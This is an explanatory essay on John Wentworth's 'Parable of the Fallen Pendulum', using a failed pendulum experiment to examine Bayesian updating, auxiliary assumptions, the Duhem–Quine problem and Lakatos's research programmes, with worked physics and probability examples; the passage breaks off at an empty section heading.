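# John Wentworth's "Parable of the Fallen Pendulum": how to respond when a theory's prediction fails

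## The fallen pendulum and the students' case against Newton

*The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum*, by John Wentworth (2024), is a two-part short story about what to conclude when a scientific theory appears to give a wrong answer. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. Wentworth posted Part 1 on 1 March 2024 on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI. It ends in the middle of a quarrel, and he asks readers what they would say. He gave his own answer twelve days later, in Part 2.

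The quarrel concerns an old problem in the philosophy of science. A theory seldom yields a testable prediction on its own. Scientists must also describe the particular apparatus, so if the prediction is wrong, the fault may lie in the theory or in the description. Scientists who always blame the theory will reject good theories because of clumsy experiments, but if they always blame the description, they can keep any theory forever.

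### The experiment

A physics class has just had introductory lectures on gravity and Newton's laws. In the lab, the students calculate that a certain pendulum will have a period (the time it takes to swing out and back) of about 3.6 seconds. They draw the weight back and let go, but the stand tips over and the pendulum falls to the floor. The students then time how often the motionless pendulum returns to the same position and record a period of about 0.0 seconds. They conclude that Newtonian mechanics is "clearly flawed".

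Wentworth leaves out the calculation, but it is a standard one. Take a weight of mass m on a string of length L, pulled aside by a small angle θ. Gravity draws the weight back towards its lowest point with a force of about mgθ, where g is 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of a freely falling object. Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) then gives mLθ″ = −mgθ, where θ″ is the rate at which the angular speed changes. The mass cancels, and the solution is a regular swing with period

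T = 2π√(L/g).

Solving this for the length of the string gives L = g(T/2π)² = 9.8 × (3.6/6.283)², or about 3.2 metres. That is very long for a classroom pendulum, since its stand would be taller than most ceilings.

The class announced in advance that the period would be about 3.6 seconds, which is the *headline prediction*. The class derived it from a *theory*, a set of general laws meant to hold across many systems, and a *model of the setup*, a simplified description of the particular system to which the theory is applied. Here the theory is Newtonian mechanics, and the model is a small weight on a straight string that hangs from a fixed point. The fixed point is an *auxiliary assumption*, a claim about the setup that the students need for the prediction but that is not part of Newton's laws. Nobody in the class stated that the stand would stay put, but the derivation depends on it because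 it measures θ around a point that does not move.

### The students' argument and the professor's replies

Wentworth makes his students "avid LessWrong readers", and they argue in the forum's own idiom. Their case runs as follows.

1. Before the experiment, the class used Newtonian mechanics to predict a period of about 3.6 seconds.
2. The pendulum came nowhere near that. Friction and other neglected effects could shift the period somewhat, but not from 3.6 seconds to 0.0.
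3. Nobody may now go back and change the prediction. If people could do that, no result would ever count against the theory.
4. The theory's long record of success may prove little. Perhaps physicists built that record by excusing cases like this one, deciding after every surprise that they had applied the theory wrongly.

The students are right about the size of the miss. Even a release from 30 degrees, well beyond the small angles for which the formula holds, would lengthen the period by less than 2 percent, or about 0.06 seconds. From the prediction and the miss they infer "a large Bayesian update" against Newtonian mechanics. A *Bayesian update* is a change in the probabilities of competing hypotheses according to how strongly each one predicted what was observed. For two hypotheses A and B the rule is short:

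odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true).

The professor first replies that the class forgot to allow for the stand, and that Newtonian mechanics predicts the fall once the mathematics includes the stand's geometry. The professor starts a diagram to show this, but the students object that it is hindsight, since the professor did not foresee the fall either. The professor then appeals to the enormous number of experiments and works of engineering that support Newton. The students ask whether all that evidence outweighs the pendulum they can see lying on the floor. The professor concedes that of course it doesn't, but says the class clearly misapplied the theory. The students then raise their suspicion about the record, and the professor is "somewhat at a loss for words".

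The remark about the stand is true, but a physicist who habitually explained failures away would have made the same remark and drawn the same diagram just as confidently. The appeal to past experiments relies on the record whose honesty the students are questioning, and "we misapplied it" is exactly the excuse they suspect physicists of having used all along. The professor needs a statement about this pendulum that could turn out to be false and that the students could test, but Part 1 contains no such statement.

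That does not make the suspicion well founded. The students raise it as a question and give no example of physicists hiding a failure. The professor never asks for one, so they win the exchange without it.

### What the fallen pendulum is evidence of

Readers took up Wentworth's invitation in the comments under *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum*, and several of them went for the inference itself.

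One commenter objected to the measurement, joking that the students should keep watching until the pendulum leaves its position and comes back, since only then can they time a period. More precisely, a period is the shortest time after which a motion repeats. An object at rest is in the same position after any interval, however short, so there is no shortest interval and the object has no period. The students recorded zero, which is in effect the limit of these intervals as they shrink.

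In the formula, T = 0 requires either a string with no length or infinitely strong gravity, so a reading of "0.0 seconds" seems to conflict with Newton's laws. The accurate description, "the pendulum did not swing", seems to be a remark about the equipment. Correcting the description does not save the main prediction, since the class expected a swing and got none, but it changes the observation that the competing hypotheses have to explain.

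The students have not named any competing hypotheses. A reader, justinpombrio, addresses this in a comment that continues Wentworth's scene. A hooded figure tells the class that they cannot update against Newtonian mechanics alone, because updates are relative and a model can lose only if others win. The figure offers two hypotheses to compare. The first is that pendulums never swing. The second is that Newtonian mechanics is correct but experiments are hard to perform, so it assigns 80 percent to the Newtonian answer and 20 percent to everything else, including 5 percent to "the pendulum fails to swing". The figure tells the students to keep comparing the two for the rest of the course.

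The table compares these two with the hypothesis the students seem to have had in mind, that Newton is right and nothing can go wrong in the lab.

| Hypothesis | About 3.6 seconds | Fails to swing | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton is right and nothing goes wrong | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |
| Newton is right and experiments are hard | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Pendulums never swing | 0% | 100% | 0% |

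The fall all but rules out the hypothesis in the top row. Suppose the students had allowed for a typical error of 0.1 seconds. Taken at face value, their 0.0 would then be 36 standard deviations from the prediction, and on a bell curve the chance of a miss that large is less than 1 in 10²⁸⁰. Any hypothesis that allowed even a one-in-a-million chance of an accident would fit the result far better, and such a hypothesis can keep all of Newton's laws.

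The next comparison is between "pendulums never swing" and "experiments are hard". The fall favours "pendulums never swing" by 100 to 5, a factor of 20. But someone who has seen playground swings and grandfather clocks might begin at 10,000 to 1 against that idea, and would still be at 500 to 1 against it after the fall. A single successful run would then more than cancel the factor of 20. Even if the idea's defenders had reserved a 1 percent chance for a swing of 3.6 seconds, that run would favour "experiments are hard" by 80 to 1.

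The students could object that justinpombrio chose the 5 percent after learning that the pendulum had fallen. That is true, but the exact figure matters little. If it had been 0.1 percent, the fall would have favoured "pendulums never swing" by 1,000 to 1, and the odds would still have been 10 to 1 against that hypothesis before the second trial. From the second trial on, the probabilities are fixed in advance, as the students' own rule requires.

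Another reader, writing as one of the students, complained instead that none of the models had done very well, so Newtonian mechanics remained suspect, and the accurate model was probably one that nobody in the room had thought of. The hooded figure returned to answer that precise models have limited domains. Nobody uses Newton's laws to predict what the teacher will wear, and what will happen in a real classroom, accidents included, also lies outside the domain of any precise model. Forecasting that requires a compound model with Newtonian mechanics as one component, and such models are "unsatisfyingly vague and cobbled together". When the pendulum does swing with a period of 3.6 seconds, a vaguer hypothesis that gave this result a probability of 80 percent gets a little less credit than one that gave it nearly 100 percent, but this loss is small compared with the risk of losing all credit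 because of one unsteady stand.

Max H, whose *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* (2024) had appeared on LessWrong two months before, responded that the students' biggest mistake is not understanding their own hypotheses in enough detail. Their failure to predict the outcome of an experiment they set up themselves is strong evidence that they cannot yet use any theory of physics well enough to make accurate predictions, but only weak evidence that a particular theory is false. Suppose beginners mispredict half of their lab results when the theory is true and 60 percent when it is false. A miss then shifts the odds against the theory by a factor of just 1.2.

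Max H also proposed ways to test how well the students understand Newton. They could work the problems in their textbook and compare their results with the answer key. Or a physicist could write some standard problems, and the students would try to predict the physicist's answers, whether or not they believed those answers would match an experiment. The second exercise is cleverer because a student who knows what the theory implies can pass it even if they think Newton was wrong.

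The students reminded Max H of a novice programmer who blames misbehaving code on the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Sometimes the compiler is broken, but a beginner who assumes so is probably wrong. When someone else in the thread drew the same comparison, a reply said that the odds depend on how well debugged the compiler is. On common hardware a compiler error is very unlikely, while on experimental hardware the code, the compiler or the chip could plausibly be at fault. For a pendulum in a school lab, Newtonian mechanics is surely comparable to a well-debugged compiler, though the students have said they doubt that it has been tested that well.

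The failed prediction is hard to blame on the students' ignorance, because the professor understands Newtonian mechanics and did not foresee the fall either, as the students point out. Nobody in the room had considered the stand, and more skill with Newton's equations would not have helped unless somebody had thought to apply them to it. Max H's comment allows for this by including a modelling error by the students or the professor among the explanations that the students should weigh against the idea that everyone in history has been rationalizing. Other explanations it lists include a prank by the professor and the possibility that they are all characters in a thought experiment. Max H asks whether the students would be willing to write down odds. They could, but somebody would have to examine the pendulum to change those odds very much, and nobody does so in Part 1.

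## How the class finds the assumption that failed

At the start of Part 2 of *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum*, the professor stops defending Newton and asks which law, assumption, approximation or piece of mathematics made the prediction fail. The professor then lists possible causes, from unnoticed forces on the weight to movement of the string's upper end. The students realize they can check these, so they split into groups to do it.

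| What the class had assumed | How a group checked it | What the group found |
|---|---|---|
| Only gravity and the string exert important forces on the weight | Rebuilt the setup and estimated the forces | True while the weight hung and fell; once it landed, the floor pushed up on it and there was significant friction |
| Mass times acceleration equals the total force (F = ma) | Compared the video with the first group's estimates of the forces | True within reasonable error |
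| Gravity accelerates objects downwards at 9.8 m/s² | Used the video, allowing for the other forces | True |
| The string is straight and its upper end is fixed | Used the video and a 3D reconstruction | True at first, then badly wrong: the string did not stay straight and its upper end moved a long way |
| The class solved its equations correctly | Solved them again numerically | True, so the equations themselves were wrong for this setup |
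| The weight has a definite position at each moment | Used the video | True, to the precision this experiment needs |

The test of F = ma could easily have been worthless. The group that estimated the forces says this was hard to do without using acceleration as a proxy. They found a clever method, but another group interrupts before they can describe it. If they had calculated each force by multiplying mass by acceleration, the next group would have "confirmed" F = ma however the weight moved. They needed to measure force independently of acceleration, for example with a spring scale in the string, which measures tension by how far its spring stretches.

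The wrong prediction counts less against Newton's theory than it might seem to, because the equations behind it apply only while the string is taut and its top stays fixed. F = ma applies even when those conditions fail.

One student notices that the parts that failed matter least for other systems. Physicists also need F = ma and the strength of gravity for a sled on a ramp, but the position of this hook matters only for this pendulum. Another student is less satisfied, because Newtonian mechanics does not fully specify how to choose the geometry and forces for a given setup, which casts some doubt on its predictive power.

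A classmate replies that the choice is limited. Physicists have to draw a diagram of which objects act on which, and common components such as springs and floors exert standard forces, so some imaginable behaviour would fit no Newtonian model. For example, if the video had shown the weight hovering with a slack string and nothing else acting on it, no change to the assumptions about the stand would have explained it.

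### Why a theory with gears can fail informatively

The professor calls the separately checkable parts of a theory or model its *gears*. People combine these parts to make a prediction, so when it fails, they can go through the details of the experiment and work out which parts were right.

The term was already in use on LessWrong. Valentine's *Gears in understanding* (2017) explains it with a row of gears in a closed box. Someone turns the leftmost gear counterclockwise. Meshed gears turn in opposite directions, so the rightmost gear could turn either way, depending on how many gears are in between. Anyone who guesses wrong learns little more than whether the total is odd or even. If the box is open, an observer can work out which way the last gear must turn. If it turns the other way, the observer's model is wrong in one of a limited number of ways. For example, the second gear might sit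 on a vertical track and slide upwards instead of rotating.

Valentine suggests three questions for judging how far a model has this property:

- If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer, and how precisely?
- How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one of its variables is different?
- If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out again?

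The class's model of the pendulum does well on all three. When its prediction fails, there are only a few assumptions that could be wrong. The length of the string and the strength of gravity determine a single period. Anyone who forgot the length could work it out from the period.

In Part 1, though, the students used this model as if it had no gears. They resemble a pupil in another of Valentine's examples, who carries the 1 when adding 25 and 18 only because a teacher said to. If the pupil then counts out 25 and 18 tokens and the total disagrees with the sum, the pupil can conclude only that the method doesn't work for tokens. Someone who understands carrying would be confident that they had added or counted wrongly.

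Wentworth's earlier post *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) offers a sharper criterion: a model with gears makes falsifiable predictions about the inside of a system, separate from its visible behaviour. Suppose hundreds of teams train algorithms to predict how a wheel turns when someone turns a crank, and the best algorithm is extremely accurate. Nobody could use it to find out whether the gearbox has three gears or five, if both versions drive the wheel in the same way. It would also fail if someone disconnected the gears with a switch that nobody had touched while the teams were collecting data. A person who had looked inside the box could see what the switch does.

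If the class had used a table of measured periods for pendulums of every length instead of Newton's laws, it would still have predicted 3.6 seconds. But the table would contain nothing about forces or the top of the string, so after the pendulum fell, the students would have had no separate assumptions to examine and no way to calculate what an unsteady stand will do.

### The calculation the professor began

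In Part 1 the students interrupted the professor's diagram of the stand. The diagram would have led to a short calculation. Wentworth gives no measurements for the stand, so the numbers below are illustrative.

We can treat the stand as a rigid object of mass M whose base extends a distance b to either side of its centre. The string hangs from a pivot at height H, directly above the centre of the base. A student supports a weight of mass m from below, with the string at an angle θ to the vertical, and then lets go.

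1. At the moment of release the weight is not yet moving, so the tension in the string only has to balance the part of gravity that acts along the string. That makes the tension mg cos θ.
2. The string pulls the pivot towards the weight with this force. The sideways part of the pull is mg sin θ cos θ and the downward part is mg cos²θ.
3. If the stand tips, it turns about the edge of its base on the side of the weight. The sideways pull acts at a height H above that edge, so its turning effect is H·mg sin θ cos θ.
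4. The stand's own weight, Mg, and the downward pull both act at a distance b from the edge and hold the stand down. Their combined turning effect is b(Mg + mg cos²θ).

The stand tips if the turning effect in step 3 is larger than the one in step 4. The g cancels, which leaves

H·m·sin θ·cos θ > b(M + m·cos²θ).

In this example, the pivot is 3.4 metres high, which leaves room for the 3.2-metre string. The weight is 1 kg, and the stand is 4 kg with a base that extends 0.2 metres each way.

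| Setup | Tipping side | Holding side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at 20° | 1.09 | 0.98 | Tips over |
| Release at 10° | 0.58 | 0.99 | Stays up |
| Release at 20°, with 1 kg added to the base | 1.09 | 1.18 | Stays up |
| Release at 20°, with a weight of 0.5 kg instead of 1 kg | 0.55 | 0.89 | Stays up |

With the original stand and weight, the limit is about 17.6 degrees. At angles like these, the sideways pull is strongest at the ends of the swing, so a stand that stays upright at the release should also stay upright during the swings that follow.

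The top row agrees with what the class saw, but that proves little, because it is easy to pick numbers that make a stand fall. The other rows are more useful because the students can test them. Using the real measurements of their stand, they can calculate the limiting angle, write it down, and then try releases on either side of it. They can also test whether the stand stays up with a lighter weight when it falls with a heavier one. The period formula gives them no reason to expect this difference, because mass cancels out of it.

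Max H suggested simpler versions in the comments. The professor could ask the students what will happen if they repeat the experiment with the stand held more firmly. Or someone could simulate the experiment using only Newtonian mechanics and check that the simulated pendulum swings when the stand is held and falls when it isn't.

### Which belief to give up

Another commenter on *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum* recognised the students' problem from "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", a 1951 essay by the philosopher W. V. Quine. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made a narrower version of the argument in 1906. He argued that physicists always test hypotheses in groups, so they cannot tell from a failed prediction alone which hypothesis is wrong.

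Quine extended the argument from physics to everything people believe. The commenter describes Quine's picture as a network of beliefs in which measurements fix the edges but don't fully determine the rest. Newton's laws are near the core, and giving them up would mean changing many other beliefs. The belief that the pendulum's stand is stable is near the edge. The commenter says that it is often reasonable for scientists to make changes near the edge, but that the fault is sometimes in the core.

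If every possible fault would be sure to spoil the prediction, a miss alone doesn't change how likely the faults are relative to one another. Suppose that before the experiment the students gave a 5 percent chance to the stand moving, another 5 percent to all other mistakes about the setup, and one in a million to F = ma being false. The chance of a miss is then about 10 percent, so after a miss each fault becomes ten times as likely as before. The moving stand goes from 5 percent to 50, and the false law from one in a million to one in 100,000, so the stand is still 50,000 times as likely as the law to be at fault. A student who began with much more doubt about F = ma would also still have the same relative odds after the miss.

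The checks can change these ratios because each one tests a different and smaller set of beliefs. The students must trust the camera to see that the top of the string moved, but they don't need to trust F = ma, so Newton's defenders and critics can agree on that finding. The test of F = ma is less independent because it relies on the other group's estimates of the forces. Quine would say that the students could still keep any belief by changing enough others, but anyone who blames F = ma now has to explain why mass times acceleration matched the forces throughout the fall.

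Another comment suggests that the students first ask which assumptions are most and least likely to be false, then choose the tests they expect to yield the most evidence. Here that surely means looking at the stand first. It was more likely to be the problem, and the video is enough to check it, whereas testing F = ma requires careful measurements of force.

### Finding the mistake on paper

One commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, offered a way to tell a misapplied theory from a false one without relying on the experiment. The commenter mentions working for five years at Draper, an American research and development laboratory, where Byrnes was a physicist from 2015 to 2021, according to *Who am I?*, a page on his website.

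In the comment, Byrnes argues that there is a right and a wrong way to apply Newton's laws in any situation. People sometimes get it wrong and notice only after running the experiment. They should then be able to find "a locally-invalid step" in the original prediction, meaning one that was wrong regardless of the experiment's result.

In an easy case from another reader, someone drops a decimal point and predicts a period of 36 seconds, but the experimenters report 3.6 seconds. That result prompts a second look at the calculation, which turns up an error that was there before the experiment.

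The class's error is harder to see because the mathematics was correct. If the upper end of the string stays fixed, the period is 3.6 seconds. The class went wrong earlier, when it assumed that the upper end was fixed because the string hung from a stand. That inference is invalid for the illustrative 4 kg stand and a release at 20 degrees. A physicist with the stand's measurements could show this without knowing the experiment's result. Without those measurements, nobody could tell whether the inference was safe, so even a check on paper requires some facts about the apparatus.

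Byrnes also distinguishes the claim that Newton's laws are meaningful from the claim that they are true. Physicists who apply the laws correctly to Mercury predict an orbit slightly different from the real one, so the laws can have a definite consequence that is false. To test whether the laws are meaningful, he proposes showing good physicists a mixture of valid and invalid steps from Newtonian problems and seeing whether they can tell which are which. This would also test the students' suspicion that physicists make up their excuses after the fact. If physicists decided what counts as a misapplication only once they knew the result, they should do badly on steps shown without a result.

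Byrnes says people can also apply the laws reliably, and cites as evidence the thousands of Newtonian predictions that turn out right on the first try every day. He acknowledges that this isn't easy. At his old job, a calculation that had to agree with experiment the first time was "pretty harrowing". Many people checked each other's work, and the customers were still sceptical.

### How often first predictions miss

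The professor warns the class that a prediction can easily fail even when the underlying theory is basically correct, and gives the example of rolling a steel ball down a toy-car ramp so that it lands in a cup. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) describes a workshop where Wentworth ran this exercise. Participants must say how far from the ramp to place the cup. They may measure anything they like, and even roll the ball down the ramp and stop it at the bottom, but they get only one full run.

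The ball's landing point depends on its speed as it leaves the ramp and on how long it takes to reach the floor. The height of the drop determines that time, so if the calculated speed is 10 percent too high, the cup will be 10 percent too far away.

The post illustrates a typical failure with a character called Alison. She treats the ramp as rigid, calculates the speed from the height the ball loses, and gets 3.4 metres per second and a distance of 0.8 metres. Then she remembers that some of the energy goes into spinning the ball. For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, that share is two-sevenths, which lowers the speed by about 15 percent. She has also seen the ramp bend when Wentworth pokes it but decides that this cannot matter much, and her ball misses the cup entirely.

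Robert, who succeeds, tests the parts separately. He films the ball as it drops and finds that its position in each frame matches the standard equations for a falling object. Next he films a run down the ramp, notices how much the ramp bends, and realises he can measure the ball's final speed from the film instead of calculating it. At the last moment he moves the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball goes in and knocks the cup over, which counts as a hit.

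In the comments under *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, Wentworth put the success rate at roughly 5 to 15 percent and attributed half of the successes to luck. For example, one participant left out a factor of 2 but got an answer that happened to work for that day's ramp. About half of those who estimated the speed from video succeeded, but Wentworth recalled only four such cases.

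These are an organiser's rough figures, but the failures are hard to blame on chance, because the ball consistently lands in the same spot. The participants' descriptions of the ramp, or their calculations, must have been wrong in some repeatable way. If around nine in ten people miss with a ball and a ramp, the 80 percent chance that the hypothesis in the pendulum lab gave the Newtonian answer was probably too high for beginners.

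But nobody seems to have traced most of these misses to a particular assumption. The character who explains the lesson to Alison admits not knowing whether the bending was the main problem. One participant who succeeded without video did the standard calculation for a rolling ball, then allowed for a 10 to 15 percent loss from the bending. That suggests the bending matters, though a single success could be luck.

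Every follow-up check in the parable gives the answer one would intuitively expect. Wentworth concedes in a footnote to Part 2 that this is one of the story's biggest departures from scientific practice. In real research, follow-up experiments may disagree with both the original model and the original experiment in new ways, which scientists then have to investigate too. For instance, a sticking spring scale could make F = ma appear to fail, or a camera lens could make a straight string look curved. The students would then need to test the scale or the lens before using it to check anything else.

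## When explaining a failure afterwards is legitimate

In *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum—Part 2*, one student accepts that the investigation worked for this pendulum but dislikes that the class examined the details of the experiment before deciding which parts of the prediction had been right. The student says this is "starting to sound suspiciously like hindsight bias again".

The professor answers that a precise prediction almost always comes with an unstated disclaimer. In full, the pendulum prediction would be roughly that the period will most probably be about 3.6 seconds, but that if it isn't, one or a few of the assumptions behind that number are false, though probably not most of them. The error would more likely be in the geometry or in a force the class left out than in F = ma.

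The disclaimer contains a *fallback prediction*, the claim that if the main prediction fails, a check will show that an auxiliary assumption was violated and that the core laws still hold. Wentworth had already stated this idea in 2021. The fallback prediction is the testable claim that the professor lacked in Part 1. If the groups had reported that the top of the string never moved, the string stayed straight and nothing unexpected touched the weight, those reports would have cast doubt on F = ma and gravity.

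The theory can also fail when it predicts the period correctly. The professor's example is a pendulum that has a period of 3.6 seconds although its string is slack. A slack string exerts no force, so according to Newton's laws the weight should fall. For a 1 kg weight released at 20 degrees, the laws require a tension of about 9.2 newtons at the ends of the swing and 11.0 newtons at the bottom. If a reliable spring scale in the string read zero throughout, the class would have serious evidence against the theory, even though the period measured with a stopwatch matched the prediction.

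### What the check is worth

An example with made-up numbers shows how much a theory should lose or regain at each stage. Suppose that:

- The supports (the stand and the hook) hold with probability 0.9, whether or not the theory is true.
- If the supports fail, the weight ends up on the floor half the time, again whether or not the theory is true.
- If the supports hold, the weight ends up on the floor with probability 0.0001 if the theory is true and 0.01 if it is false.
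- A video shows whether the supports held, and it is right 99 percent of the time.

If the theory is true, the chance of finding the weight on the floor is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.050. If it is false, the chance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.059. The two chances are close because most falls happen when the supports fail, and the supports are equally likely to fail whether or not the theory is true. The table gives the probability of the theory for a student who starts out mildly in favour of it and for one who starts out almost certain of it.

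| Stage | Mildly in favour | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| After the fall, before anyone watches the video | 0.56 | 0.9988 |
| The video shows that the supports failed | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| The video shows that the supports held | 0.09 | 0.984 |

The explanation "the stand fell over" can return the theory to its earlier probability but no higher, because the stand is no more likely to fall if Newton is right. The explanation also has to fit the video. At 0.56, the mildly favourable student sees a chance of about 92 percent that the video will show the supports were at fault. The fallback prediction differs from an excuse because it carries the remaining 8 percent chance that the video will count heavily against the theory.

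The last figure in the table looks like stubbornness. After a video shows the supports holding, the almost certain student still believes the theory and puts the probability that the video is wrong at about 0.84. A second camera with independent errors would settle most of the doubt about the video. If it also showed the supports holding, the student's probability for the theory would drop to about 0.91.

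This way of dividing the blame is a standard Bayesian response to the Duhem–Quine problem. Michael Strevens argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he proposed another. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives Strevens's formula. If h is the theory, a is the auxiliary assumption and d is the failed prediction, then

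P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) ÷ (1 − P(a|h)·P(h)).

If P(a|h) = 0.9, a failed prediction lowers a theory's probability from 0.999 to only 0.990, but from 0.60 to 0.13, not 0.56. The formula assumes that the failure affects the theory only by showing that h and a are not both true. That suits a class that hears only "the prediction was wrong". Students who can see a pendulum on the floor know more, because on almost anyone's theory a fall suggests that the supports failed. The formula therefore doesn't apply to the fallen pendulum. Gershman notes Strevens's warning about such cases and adds that they are probably rare.

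Gershman, a psychologist, is mainly interested in why people's beliefs survive contrary evidence. He argues that this needn't be a bias, because it can be rational to blame a less certain auxiliary assumption instead. He leaves open whether people reason this way.

The same arithmetic protects a false theory held with equal confidence, so the 0.999 needs a justification. For Newton, the justification is the theory's track record, which the students suspect. But their suspicion is itself an auxiliary hypothesis, that physicists explain their failures away, and it needs checking too because it lets the students discount any amount of favourable evidence. Gershman describes a good check from the 1920s, when Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from charged particles that Ernest Rutherford's assistants could not see. James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes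 at the same rate even when no particles could have been there.

### Neptune and Vulcan

A commenter on *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum—Part 1* cites Uranus and Mercury, two planets that did not move as Newton's laws predicted. In both cases, astronomers proposed that the gravity of an undiscovered planet was disturbing the orbit, which turned out to be true for Uranus but not for Mercury.

The commenter gets some of the history wrong when he describes both anomalies as drifts of the perihelion, the point where a planet is closest to the Sun, and dates good evidence for both to the early 1800s. Only Mercury's anomaly was a perihelion drift, an excess of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and Urbain Le Verrier did not announce it until 1859. Uranus moved slightly too fast for some years and then slightly too slowly, because Neptune pulled it forwards until Uranus overtook it and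 backwards after that. The commenter calls the evidence in the two cases "the same", but it was only similar.

In the mid-1840s Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that an unseen planet could explain the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Unlike the fallen stand, this discovery should have made people more confident in Newton's theory than they were before the anomaly. Le Verrier and Adams had used the theory to work out where the planet was, and someone who blamed the law of gravity instead had no reason to look there.

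Le Verrier then proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which he called Vulcan. In 1859 Lescarbault, a French doctor and amateur astronomer, reported a black dot crossing the Sun, with an orbital period of 19 days. By Newton's laws, a planet with that period would be about a seventh as far from the Sun as Earth is and would never appear more than about 8 degrees from the Sun. Astronomers could hope to see it only when it crossed the Sun's face or during a total eclipse. Two experienced observers, Watson and Swift, also reported seeing it, but others could not consistently repeat the sightings. Photographs of the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 showed no such planet. Le Verrier had died convinced that Vulcan existed. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's drift without another planet.

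Vulcan was a reasonable proposal because it gave astronomers a place to look, and they had just found Neptune by the same method. Nobody in 1860 could have known from the form of the explanation that it would fail. By 1908 the fallback prediction looked weak, since astronomers had searched for half a century without finding the violated assumption. Still, most astronomers kept Newton's theory until they had Einstein's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* reports that Lakatos, a philosopher of science, thought they were right to.

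The students' ban on hindsight would also have ruled out some of Einstein's evidence, because he explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for 56 years. The commenter who raised the two planets says that such "postdictions" are less impressive than predictions but are still evidence, and that the students' biggest problem is their refusal to use hindsight at all. The Mercury case supports this view, because general relativity had no adjustable quantity that Einstein could tune to match the drift.

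### Productive repairs and ad hoc patches

Gershman calls even the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc, because astronomers proposed it to explain a failed prediction. The term is more useful if limited to an *ad hoc patch*, which is a change made only to save a theory from a failed prediction, with no new testable consequence. The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both had such consequences, so neither was a patch.

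Physicists once believed that a medium called the ether filled space and carried light. When Michelson and Morley's experiments seemed to contradict this theory, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to produce the results. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that this proposal only restored agreement between theory and experiment.

A reader of Part 1 gives a rough way to measure how suspicious such a rescue is. Newtonian mechanics leaves open which system it is applied to, and the smaller the share of possible systems that would explain the result, the more suspicious the class should be. The explanation for the pendulum is not very suspicious by this measure, because many combinations of light stands, narrow bases and wide swings would make the stand tip over. An explanation that requires an effect of exactly the right size is more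 suspicious.

Checking each repair separately may not be enough. Lakatos showed this in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) with an imaginary case in which a physicist before Einstein finds that a small planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts.

1. The physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling it. That planet would be too small for existing telescopes, so an astronomer spends three years building a bigger one and sees nothing.
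2. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unknown planet. A satellite goes up and finds no cloud.
3. The physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Another satellite finds no field.
4. The physicist thinks of something else, or everyone forgets the matter.

Any of these discoveries would have been a triumph for Newton's theory, yet none of the failures counts against it. Lakatos concludes that even Newton's theory may not forbid any observable event, because it forbids an event only if nothing else is interfering. This weakens the classmate's point that some imaginable behaviour would fit no Newtonian model, since Lakatos's physicist would respond to a weight hovering on a slack string by looking for a hidden magnet.

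A Bayesian would reply that the failures accumulate as evidence against Newton. Suppose each proposed object has an even chance of being found if Newton is right and almost none if he is wrong. Each failed search then halves the odds on Newton. A physicist who began at 999 to 1 would still be at about 125 to 1 after failing to find the planet, the cloud and the field, but ten failures would bring the odds down to roughly even. Lakatos would have rejected this calculation, since he accepted Popper's argument that every theory has a probability of zero.

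Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of repairs, which he called a research programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a programme's members keep a "hard core" of laws and revise the auxiliary hypotheses around it. The programme is progressive if each revision predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose defenders explained events such as the Hungarian uprising of 1956 only after they had happened. By this standard, the class's discovery about the stand is a modest start, and it becomes a productive repair if the students use it to calculate the angle at which the stand will tip and the stand then tips at that angle.

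Lakatos had also written a classroom dialogue about a similar quarrel in mathematics. A teacher presents a proof that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A student produces a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, for which the result is 4. Another student, Gamma, demands that the teacher scrap the conjecture, since a single counterexample is enough to refute it. The teacher replies that even if the conjecture is false, the proof is valuable because it splits the conjecture into smaller claims. The class can then ask which of those claims failed, much as with the pendulum.

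The encyclopedia also warns that if the teacher answers every counterexample by adding a condition that excludes it, the theorem narrows until it covers only the solids for which the formula is true. The pendulum's equivalent would be "the period is 3.6 seconds unless something makes it different", which nobody could refute or use to build a clock.

Lakatos set no deadline for a repair to succeed, and he probably could not have. Copernicus put the Earth in orbit around the Sun in 1543, which implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. For almost three centuries astronomers saw no shift. Defenders of the theory said the stars were too far away, and an opponent could have called this an excuse at any time before 1838, when instruments became good enough to detect the shift.

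### Assumptions that nobody stated

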